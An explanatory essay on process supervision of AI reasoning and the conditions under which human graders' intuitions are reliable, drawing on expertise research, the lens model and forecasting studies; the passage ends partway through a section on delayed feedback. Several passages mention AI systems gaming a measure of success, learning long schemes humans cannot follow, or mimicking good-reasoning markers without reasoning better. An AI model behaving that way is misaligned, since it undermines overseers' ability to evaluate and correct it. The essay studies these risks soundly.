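# When human graders of AI reasoning can be trusted: the conditions for reliable expert intuition

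## Grading AI reasoning and the conditions for reliable intuition

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and automated research assistants, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. A developer can train a model on whether its final result was good (outcome supervision) or on judgments of the steps it wrote along the way (process supervision). In the original form of process supervision, a human grader reads the reasoning and gives each step a verdict (a step label), such as positive, neutral or negative.

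A grader can check a line of arithmetic by redoing it, but a step in a research plan or policy argument often can't be checked that way, so the grader relies on a feeling that the step seems promising. Such a judgment, made without deliberate reasoning, is an intuition. Psychologists have studied intuition for decades in nurses, chess masters, stockbrokers and court judges, and they broadly agree on when it deserves trust. The situation has to contain features that bear on the outcome, the person judging needs long practice with clear feedback on past cases, and the task has to stay the same. Much of the case for process supervision depends on whether the people who grade AI reasoning work under these conditions.

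### From a verdict to a training signal

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on grade-school word problems with both kinds of feedback. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. One model worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The answer is correct, so outcome supervision rewards the whole solution. Under process supervision, a grader stops at the false line and marks it wrong.

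The two kinds of training produced similar error rates on final answers. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate worked solutions written by people (the simplest form of process supervision in the study) got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the correct answer, graders found a bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These two figures are uncertain because graders often disagreed, even on school arithmetic. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if two graders must both see the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

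No developer can afford a grader for every step that a system writes in training. Graders' verdicts therefore go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict them and then scores new reasoning in the graders' place. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual form. The reward model takes the problem and the steps up to step $t$ and puts out a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. With $y_t$ for the step label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), training adjusts the reward model to make this penalty small:

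$$-\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

If the grader passed the step, the loss is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 1.6 for a score of 0.2, so training pushes the score up. The grader's label is the only term in the formula that represents whether the step is good. If graders regularly pass a type of step that reads well but makes no progress toward a solution, training pushes up the scores for that type too.

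The scores then guide the system's output and training. In one set-up that Uesato and colleagues tried, the language model wrote 96 candidates for the next step and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This repeated until the solution was finished or reached 15 steps. The researchers then trained the language model to imitate the resulting solutions. They started with fewer than 10,000 step labels, but a single problem could require as many as 1,440 scores, so a small habit in the grading could be applied many times.

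People now do a smaller share of this work. Zheng and colleagues describe a field that began with human labels for each reasoning step and has since added automated and mixed labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that uses no step labels. A model writes out its checks of each step, predicts whether the final answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. A small model trained on only 3,200 solutions, each with a label for its final answer, scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. It outscored every other trained process reward model in the comparison.

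Most of these methods need a reliable check, such as a known answer, a proof checker or code that runs, and mathematics and programming have such checks. Human graders are hardest to replace in work whose results nobody can look up, which is also where its advocates most wanted to use process supervision.

### Work whose results come too late

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the argument in 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation that was then building an AI research assistant. They named long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as tasks for which developers have no outcomes to train on. Collecting them is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". A system that forecasts a vaccine's effects over several decades would have to wait that long for each training signal. But outcome data is easy to collect for holding people's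 attention or persuading them in a short conversation, so a field that trains only on outcomes will get good at those things sooner.

People already trust some reasoning before they see its results. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. For an AI system that advises a business, outcome supervision would mean training on the returns from trades, product launches and hires. Process supervision would mean training it to imitate actions that look good, before the results are known, to a human supervisor who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the process-supervised adviser would be safer, since it has less to gain from gaming the measure of success.

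The general approach is to break a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves, and to have people judge those. The telescope example makes this approach look a little better than it is, because the telescope's builders had well-understood parts to combine. Nobody has a comparable set of parts for policy on subjects such as AI or pensions.

One objection to process supervision is that it shifts the hard part to humans. Uesato and colleagues concede that it generally requires more human understanding, and they give computer chip layout as an example. A developer training on outcomes only has to measure power consumption and chip area, while training on process requires someone who knows in detail what a good layout looks like when it is half done.

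Defenders of this kind of training reply that somebody has to predict which action leads to good long-term effects, because no one can wait a hundred years to give feedback on a single action. If the AI system makes the prediction, people need some reason to believe that it picks the actions they would call good, and nobody has a reliable way to provide one. Defenders conclude that a human has to make the prediction, perhaps with the system's help.

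Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned much the same idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards. Under MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) the system maximises only

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may take as long as needed over that estimate, and may use prediction markets or whole research projects. What the overseer should leave out is the actual result of the action, because a reward that depends on results can teach the system long schemes that no human follows. In the paper's small test environments better foresight produced better behaviour, though even noisy foresight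 could work well.

MONA can prevent a system from learning some good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A human overseer could not have predicted how good it was, so a system under MONA would have had no reason to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

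The reply seems right that somebody must do the predicting, but it leaves open whether anybody can. That question matters even more under MONA, which doesn't allow an action's result to be used to correct the grader's verdict on that action. A grader could still learn from other cases, if there are any with known results.

### A memo in five steps

Suppose an education ministry asks an AI system what to do about a teacher shortage, and the system writes a five-step memo. The figures in this example are invented.

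1. The shortage comes mainly from teachers leaving, so the memo will look at retention and set recruitment aside.
2. According to the ministry's records, 30% of new teachers leave within five years.
3. A yearly bonus of $4,000 for each of the 12,000 teachers in their first five years would cost $48 million a year.
4. The bonus would cut departures in this group by a fifth.
5. The ministry should fund the bonus for ten years and leave the number of training places as it is.

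A grader can settle step 2, a factual claim, by checking the records, and step 3, a calculation, by multiplying. These are checks by rule, which means that competent people who follow the procedure should reach the same verdict whether or not they like the memo.

Graders have no such procedure for the choice of approach in step 1 or the recommendation in step 5. They have to sense whether looking at retention is a promising way to start, or whether ten years of bonuses is a wise use of the money. A grade of "positive" on either step is a forecast. Step 4, a causal claim, requires both rules and judgment. The grader can check by rule whether the study behind the claim had a comparison group, but has to judge whether its result will carry over to this ministry's teachers.

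The research on expert intuition applies mainly to steps that graders judge by intuition. In mathematics, where graders could have a reference solution beside them as they labelled, most of the work was checking. In a memo like this one, the steps that matter most to the ministry are the ones a grader cannot check.

### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

The best-known account of when to trust such a sense is Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but after several years of trying to find out where they differed, they reported that they agreed on most of the substance.

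Daniel Kahneman came from research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the errors they cause. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Each time he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could tell how that person would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling persisted, and Kahneman named it the illusion of validity. At about that time he read a review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of some 20 studies that compared human forecasters, most of them clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used less information. Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, in 1969, found that trained statisticians, including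 two textbook authors, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

Gary Klein came from naturalistic decision making, the study of experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues asked how commanders of firefighting crews choose between options under time pressure. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The fire reminded the commander of something from ten or more years of earlier fires, and a plausible action came to mind with it. The commander then imagined carrying out that action to see whether it would work. If it wouldn't, the commander changed it or considered the next most plausible action.

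Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed them in detail about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, meaning features of the case that the nurse could observe. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the cues, which became part of a training programme for new nurses.

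Kahneman and Klein both accept the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory provides the answer. A nurse can recognize that an infant is ill in the same way that anyone can recognize that a friend is tired.

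This definition makes intuition less mysterious, and it also implies limits. If intuition is recognition, it depends on two conditions. The situation must contain something to recognise, and the person must have had the chance to learn it.

One condition is a high-validity environment, where observable cues have stable relations to later events or to the results of possible actions. Psychologists since the 1950s have measured the strength of such relations with a tool called the lens model. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives signs beforehand, whereas a share that is about to rise probably gives none that the public can see, since buyers would already have acted on them and moved the price. The paper rates the validity of medicine and firefighting as fairly high, and that of individual share prices and long-term political forecasts as close to zero. An environment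 can be uncertain and still have high validity, as poker does, because a skilled player finds better bets over time even though many of them lose.

The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours, while a small child can learn to tell dogs from cats after relatively few examples. Practice with misleading feedback can be worse than none, and Robin Hogarth coined the term "wicked environment" for settings where this happens.

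The word "stable" in the definition of validity also requires stationarity, which means that the relation between cues and outcomes must not change between when the judge learns it and when they use it. Kahneman and Klein don't list this requirement separately for human judges, but they do for algorithms, which they would trust only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete.

The paper is a review by two researchers who had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate, and it reports no new experiment. Most of the evidence that expert intuition fails comes from comparing recorded predictions with what happened. The evidence that it succeeds is often weaker, because researchers in Klein's tradition most commonly identify experts by asking their colleagues. Burgman, McBride and others asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions.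 The experts ranked one another consistently, but the rankings were a poor guide to who did well. The evidence from the nurses is stronger because their judgments could be checked against later blood tests.

Still, other reviewers have reached the same conclusion. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions, namely a predictable task and clear, prompt feedback. They also warn against taking good reasoning as proof of expertise, which is uncomfortable for anyone who grades written reasoning. An astrologer, for example, can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour without any of it matching what people do.

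### Which professions have it

James Shanteau had already sorted professions by whether experience in them produces skill. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the lists.

| Evidence found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
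| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Intelligence and education do not separate these groups, since psychiatrists train for longer than grain inspectors. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) looked for the difference in the tasks. His factors included the two conditions above, which he described as predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback. He added that experts do better with static material than with changing material. For example, a soil sample stays the same while the judge examines it, but a college applicant goes on changing for years after the admissions officer has decided. Shanteau used the same point to explain why two research literatures had contradicted each other for so long. Researchers who found that experts performed poorly had mostly studied judgments of human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, while those who found that experts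 performed well had mostly studied static subjects such as physics.

A grader of AI reasoning does not fit neatly into either group. A page of reasoning, like a soil sample, does not change while the grader examines it. But its subject may change, as in a memo on teachers' careers, and the system that wrote it changes with every round of training. Checking step 3 of the memo is close to an accountant's work. Judging step 5 is closer to the work of an intelligence analyst, who belongs to the group whose judgment tends to be unreliable.

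The professions that appear on both lists may be the most useful to consider. Kahneman and Klein describe them as having fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they believe it is the norm. An auditor may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler make the same distinction between valuing a share, which experts can do, and predicting changes in its price, which hardly anyone can do for long.

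Short-term and long-term judgments in such a job use the same knowledge and feel much the same to the person making them. Kahneman's explanation is that these professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which makes them justifiably confident, while feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. They then extend that confidence to their long-term judgments, where it isn't justified.

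A developer would probably hire an education economist to grade the memo on teachers. Referees and colleagues have spent years correcting the economist's judgments about whether a study supports a claim, so the economist should do well on much of step 4. But the economist may never have learned how any ten-year bonus scheme they recommended turned out. A doctorate in the right subject would appear to qualify them for both steps. The evidence on fractionation suggests that developers should ask about a grader's skill at each kind of step separately.

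### Why confidence does not settle it

Graders mostly cannot tell which of their own verdicts came from recognition and which from something else. When people lack skill, an answer often still comes to mind, in the same way a skilled one would. Kahneman and Klein describe a common mechanism, attribute substitution, in which the mind replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, people told that Julie could read fluently at age four readily guess her college grades. Their guess matches how impressive her early reading was, although early reading is only weakly related to college grades. A grader asked whether step 1 of the memo will prove fruitful could easily answer a different question, whether it is well put.

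This can happen even with steps that a grader could check by rule. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but a few seconds of addition would show that it costs 5. About half the students at the most selective American universities, and about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, gave the wrong answer even though they knew the arithmetic needed to check it.

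A grader's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is reliable, because confidence tends to follow how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality. Redundant and flimsy information can therefore make a grader very sure. Kahneman could form a coherent story about each officer candidate he assessed. An AI-written memo is likely to seem coherent too, since fluent, consistent prose is what language models produce most easily.

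Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and learn within 24 hours whether they were right.

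Klein's experts do a little better than this suggests, because forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists often refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and a good physician may notice that a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein attribute the refusals to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Noticing an odd case takes skill at reading the case, but people seem to have little comparable ability to tell where their own hunches come from.

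It would not help much to have graders rate their confidence in each step label and give more weight to the labels they are sure of. Those ratings might be informative on steps 2 and 3 of the memo. On step 5, they would be informative only if the grader had already had the practice and feedback needed to judge that step reliably. Kahneman and Klein advise evaluating a judgment by the environment and the judge's history of learning in it, rather than by the judge's confidence. For step 5, that means asking whether anything visible in a recommendation has a stable relation to how such policies turn out, and whether this grader has had the chance to learn that relation.

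## What a reasoning step reveals about its consequences

Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and an outcome. Psychologists can use the lens model to calculate how much it limits a judge's accuracy.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study vision. People infer an object's distance from cues, such as the image on the retina, rather than perceiving it directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example a 1955 study in which Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 1 means that estimates and scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means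 that they have no straight-line relation.

The criterion is the true value the judge is trying to estimate, here the IQ score. The cues stand between the criterion and the judgment like a lens, and each cue has some relation to both. For step 5 of the memo on teachers, the criterion is how well the bonus scheme turns out, and the cues include the evidence the memo cites and the alternatives it discusses.

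A judge can fail by giving cues the wrong weights. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn but paid too much attention to a player's appearance. A judge can also be inconsistent, and people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Even a careful judge will do badly if the cues carry little information about the criterion.

The lens model equation separates these problems. A researcher fits two linear regressions to the same set of cues, one that predicts the criterion and one that predicts the judge's verdicts. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the cues, and each leaves a residual, the part that the weighted sum does not explain. The judge's accuracy is then

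$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- $R_e$ is environmental predictability, the correlation between the criterion and the best prediction of it from a weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the prediction of them from the same cues. It is high when the judge uses the cues in the same way every time.
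- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as they actually matter.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals. It is above zero when the judge picks up something useful that the listed cues, or a simple weighted sum of them, leave out.

The equation has two terms because regression residuals are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. If you write the criterion and the judgment each as a prediction plus a residual and multiply them out, the products of a prediction and a residual average to zero. The product of the two predictions gives the first term, and the product of the two residuals gives the second.

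### A ceiling that no grader can lift

The values in the following two examples are invented, and $C = 0$ in both. When a grader checks algebra, the page contains nearly everything that determines whether a line is right, and the grader knows what to look for, so $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are all 0.9. Accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. When a grader judges the long-run effect of a policy, matching ($G$) and consistency ($R_s$) are still decent, at 0.7 each, but predictability ($R_e$) is only 0.3. Accuracy is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.15.

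Suppose the grader compares two cases picked at random and says which is better. If judgments and true values both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means the grader picks correctly about 76% of the time. A correlation of 0.15 means about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

If a perfect grader replaced the second one, weighting every cue correctly and applying those weights consistently, $G$ and $R_s$ would both be 1, and accuracy would be 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This grader would pick the better of two policies about 60% of the time. Better hiring and training can raise $G$ and $R_s$ but not $R_e$, which depends on the task.

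The ceiling depends on which cues the grader has. A grader who knows that a neighbouring region tried the same bonus has a cue that the memo lacks. That cue counts towards $R_e$ if a researcher lists it and towards $C$ if not. So a ministry that wants better verdicts on step 5 would probably gain more from running a pilot scheme, or looking for similar schemes elsewhere, than from asking the grader to reread the memo.

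### Five decades of lens model studies

Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled studies of 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. Their 2007 working version, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 single judgments, gives these averages:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement, $r_a$ | 0.55 |
| Matching, $G$ | 0.81 |
| Environmental predictability, $R_e$ | 0.79 |
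| Consistency, $R_s$ | 0.80 |
| Correlation of residuals, $C$ | 0.05 |

People are fairly good at this on average. Across the tasks, the predictability of the environment had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or with consistency (0.08). In the smaller group of field studies, however, judges were more consistent when the environment was more predictable.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) and consistency (0.52) than with predictability (0.40), so differences in accuracy came more from the judge than from the task. This is weaker evidence against putting so much weight on predictability than it seems. Their lens model analysis could include only studies with a known criterion, and about four in five of the tasks came from laboratories. Tasks like a ten-year forecast of teacher retention are rare in such a collection, and when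 most tasks are fairly predictable, predictability can't explain much of the difference between them. I would treat the averages as a guide to checking steps 2 and 3 of the memo, but as a poor guide to judging step 5.

The match between people's cue weights and the environment averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and a page of argument has far more than three. Experts were also no more accurate than novices. After adjusting for differences between their tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own weights more consistently, but that those weights matched the environment no better. An expert grader's labels could therefore be very consistent even if the grader misjudges which cues matter.

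These averages probably understate people's abilities a little, because errors in measuring the criterion lower correlations. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected for such errors in 31 studies of judges who got no feedback and found higher values for the components of the equation (*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*).

### Four things a grader may have to predict

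"Is this step good?" can mean at least four different things, and the answers lie in different places.

| What the grader judges | Example in the memo | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | Step 3: 12,000 bonuses of $4,000 come to $48 million | On the page |
| Factual truth | Step 2: 30% of new teachers leave within five years | In the ministry's records |
| Causal effect | Step 4: the bonus would cut departures by a fifth | In the future, compared with a future without the bonus |
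| Whether a line of work is worth pursuing | Step 1: look at retention first; step 5: fund the bonus for ten years | In the future, compared with what the other options would have brought |

The text of a reasoning step almost perfectly predicts whether the step is logically valid, but it can be a poor cue to whether the step is factually true. "30% of new teachers leave" and "20% of new teachers leave" look equally plausible in a memo. A grader who has no access to the records, or no time to open them, can only guess whether the figure is right.

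Graders have some cues for judging causal claims, such as the quality of the study behind step 4. But teachers also leave because of rents, workload and better jobs elsewhere, and the memo can't show how those will change. Nobody can observe how many teachers would have left without the bonus, so even in ten years the ministry will have only an estimate of the criterion.

The value of a line of work is even harder to judge. Whether it was wise to start with retention depends on what the later steps show and on what a memo about recruitment would have shown. Step 1 also combines a claim that the shortage comes mainly from departures with a decision to set recruitment aside. A grader might check the claim against the records, find it true and mark the whole step positive, which also endorses the decision without any evidence that it was wise.

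The same person can judge logic and facts well but effects and directions poorly. Suppose a grader has matching and consistency of 0.9 on every task. If predictability is 0.95, a reasonable figure for arithmetic or for a fact with the records at hand, accuracy is 0.77. If predictability is 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.24. The grader is the same in both cases, so the task alone produces this fractionated expertise. In practice, matching would probably also be lower for effects and directions, since the grader has had less chance to learn the right weights.

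The predictability of 0.3 is only an illustration, and some long-run questions are easier to predict than others. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, though not on every subject.

### What forecasters' explanations reveal

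Forecasting tournaments offer a direct test of whether written reasoning contains valid cues. Forecasters give a probability for an event and write a short explanation, called a rationale. Once the outcome is known, weeks or months later, researchers can compare the rationale with the accuracy of the forecast.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) looked for two features in particular in forecasters' rationales. One was the use of a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that suggests how often an event happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which is a start on a comparison class. The other feature was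 dialectical complexity, which is high when a text weighs opposing considerations.

Software scored 27,507 rationales by 485 online workers for their use of comparison classes and their dialectical complexity. A forecaster's average use of comparison classes correlated 0.18 with accuracy, and average dialectical complexity correlated 0.20, compared with 0.12 for word count. In an earlier and larger tournament, whose forecasters ranged from untrained people to "superforecasters" chosen for their track records, the correlations for the two features were 0.32 and 0.28.

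Other cues did not predict accuracy consistently across the two tournaments. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" correlated with better forecasts among the online workers (0.17) but had almost no relation to accuracy in the other tournament (0.03). Forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning also predicted accuracy less well than the text they wrote. In one year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated 0.15 with accuracy, while the software's analysis of their writing correlated 0.33.

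The most thorough test so far is by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They drew up 60 patterns of good and bad reasoning, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. A language model, GPT-4o, scored 55,463 rationales for each pattern on a scale from 0 to 2, and a regression combined the scores into one. They measured accuracy with the Brier score,

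$$(\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. If other recent forecasters had a median of 60%, the crowd scores 0.16, and the forecaster has beaten the crowd by 0.12.

The combined score correlated 0.19 with how far a single forecast beat the crowd, and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Much of the gap is due to luck, since an event that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Averaging over many forecasts removes most of that noise. When the researchers applied the same scoring to a separate set of forecasts, made after GPT-4o's training data ended, the correlations were nearly as high (0.16 and 0.46). Written reasoning therefore contains valid cues about the future, but the cues in a single short piece are weak.

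Human readers had rated the quality of some of the same rationales during the tournament. On that subset, their ratings correlated 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the combined score correlated 0.23. In the lens model, 0.23 is a rough estimate of $R_e$ for those cues, and 0.07 is the readers' achievement. If $C$ is zero, then $G \times R_s$ is about 0.3, less than half of the 0.66 that Karelaia and Hogarth report as typical. The comparison is a bit unfair to the readers, who may not have been trying to predict accuracy, but a grader who labels steps as positive or negative is in much the same position.

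The readers seem to have relied heavily on length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated 0.62 with its average rating, though length had almost no relation to whether a single forecast was accurate. This bias matters more for training than the readers' low accuracy does, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of labels, while a shared preference for long answers does not.

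In the separate set of forecasts, people's ratings of a rationale's helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the combined score did. The ratings were much less useful for identifying good forecasters.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues also found that bad reasoning is easier to spot than excellent reasoning. When they ranked the forecasts by combined score, accuracy improved by 0.09 within the bottom third, 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. This pattern suits a grader who only has to reject poor steps. It is less encouraging for a method in which a reward model picks the best of 96 candidate steps, as in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, because the model must choose among the highest-scoring steps, where the text reveals little about accuracy.

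The outcomes of all these forecasts were known within about a year, and the forecasters were not tailoring their rationales to GPT-4o. A ten-year policy is probably harder to judge from its rationale, and a system trained to score well on such markers could learn to produce them without reasoning any better.

### Is good process good in itself?

One could argue that graders should reward sound reasoning for its own sake and not try to predict outcomes. A poker player who bets at good odds and loses has still played well, and a policy can fail through bad luck even if the memo behind it was careful.

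Nobody needs an outcome study to show that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. A developer may also want reasoning that people can follow, for the sake of safety, even if the results are somewhat worse.

For causal claims and choices of direction, the poker example supports the opposite conclusion. We know that the player bet at good odds because someone can calculate the odds or has watched thousands of hands. The results of many hands are relevant to whether the bet was good, even though the result of one hand is not. "Consider the alternatives" and "start from similar past cases" are good standards if reasoning that meets them tends to do better, and somebody has to find out whether it does. The astrologer Larrick and Feiler describe also meets a process standard, that of consistency.

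Experts' ideas about good process can hold up well when tested. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues wrote down in advance whether each pattern should go with better or worse forecasts. Of the 36 patterns clearly related to forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the expected direction. They expected one of the two exceptions, "wallowing in uncertainty", to do harm, but it went with slightly better accuracy. However, their predictions drew on years of research by others who had scored forecasts against events. Someone drawing up standards for a ten-year education policy has much less to draw on.

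Judging people by a standard can fail to make them more accurate, even when there is evidence for the standard. In the fourth year of the larger tournament, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, which earlier research had linked to better accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues report that, among trained forecasters working alone, those judged on process wrote an average of 62 words per rationale, against 46 in the ordinary trained group. Their accuracy was practically the same, at 0.00 against 0.01 on a standardised scale where higher is better. Teams judged on process also wrote more (73 words against 54) and were no more accurate (0.18 against 0.21). A regression over all four years found a small benefit of 0.04 from process accountability, compared with 0.09 from training alone. Among forecasters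 working alone, the group judged on both process and accuracy was the most accurate, at 0.09, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so that lead could be due to chance.

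## What feedback teaches a judge

Graders learn from teachers and textbooks how much weight to give some cues. For the other cues, they have to work out the weight from outcome feedback, which is information about how the cases they judged turned out.

Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but that more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

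*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever at a very early stage. He believed that the disease showed in the tongue, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his forecast, and he was always right. He was giving his patients the disease because he did not wash his hands, a detail that Kahneman and Klein add in their version.

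The physician's case is Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment, one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects each outcome to the judgment it bears on. The case also shows that Kahneman and Klein's phrase "rapid and unequivocal" does not fully describe good feedback. The physician's feedback was clear and came soon enough, but each new patient made him more confident in a false belief.

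### Learning in one setting and judging in another

Hogarth and colleagues explain the difference between kind and wicked environments using two settings. In the learning setting, a person learns how a cue relates to an outcome. In the target setting, they use that relation to judge new cases. In their example, a personnel manager tests job applicants and knows how earlier recruits with various scores performed. If the new applicants resemble the earlier recruits, the environment is kind, even if the test predicts performance only roughly, because the errors are due only to chance.

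The environment becomes wicked when the two settings differ systematically. Perhaps the firm hired only people who scored above 10, so the manager has never seen how the others would have done. The local university may have lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates may have stopped applying, without the manager noticing. High scorers may have had excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. Or the manager may be judging candidates by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with the job.

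More experience helps with chance errors but often not with systematic ones. If a hiring test is noisy, seeing more recruits brings the manager closer to the true relation between scores and job performance. But if the firm never hires low scorers, more recruits won't show the manager how low scorers would have performed. People tend to assume that the setting they learned in matches the one where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues think it is unclear how even someone who knows that cases are missing should correct for them.

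For a grader of policy memos, the learning setting consists of the plans whose results they have seen, and the target setting is the memo in front of them. The two can differ in several ways.

### Feedback that comes late

The bonus in the memo on teachers would run for ten years. Most experiments on delayed feedback use delays of only a few seconds, and even those can affect learning.

In Maddox, Ashby and Bohil's *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2003), volunteers sorted striped patches into two categories. After each patch, they found out whether they were right, either at once or after a delay of up to 10 seconds. The patches differed in the width and tilt of their stripes. In one version of the task, a simple rule separated the categories, such as putting all the narrow stripes together. In the other, the category depended on a combination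 of width and tilt that is hard to put into words, so people had to learn it by feel.

Delaying feedback made people less accurate when they had to learn the categories by feel, but made no difference when a simple rule was enough. The researchers fitted models to each person's answers and found that, with delayed feedback, more people fell back on simple rules that did not suit the categories.

The usual explanation is that people learn in two ways. They can state a rule and keep it in mind until feedback arrives. They can also gradually learn to link what they see with a response, without any rule, but only if feedback arrives while the brain's trace of both is fresh. Intuition in Simon's sense seems closer to this gradual learning.

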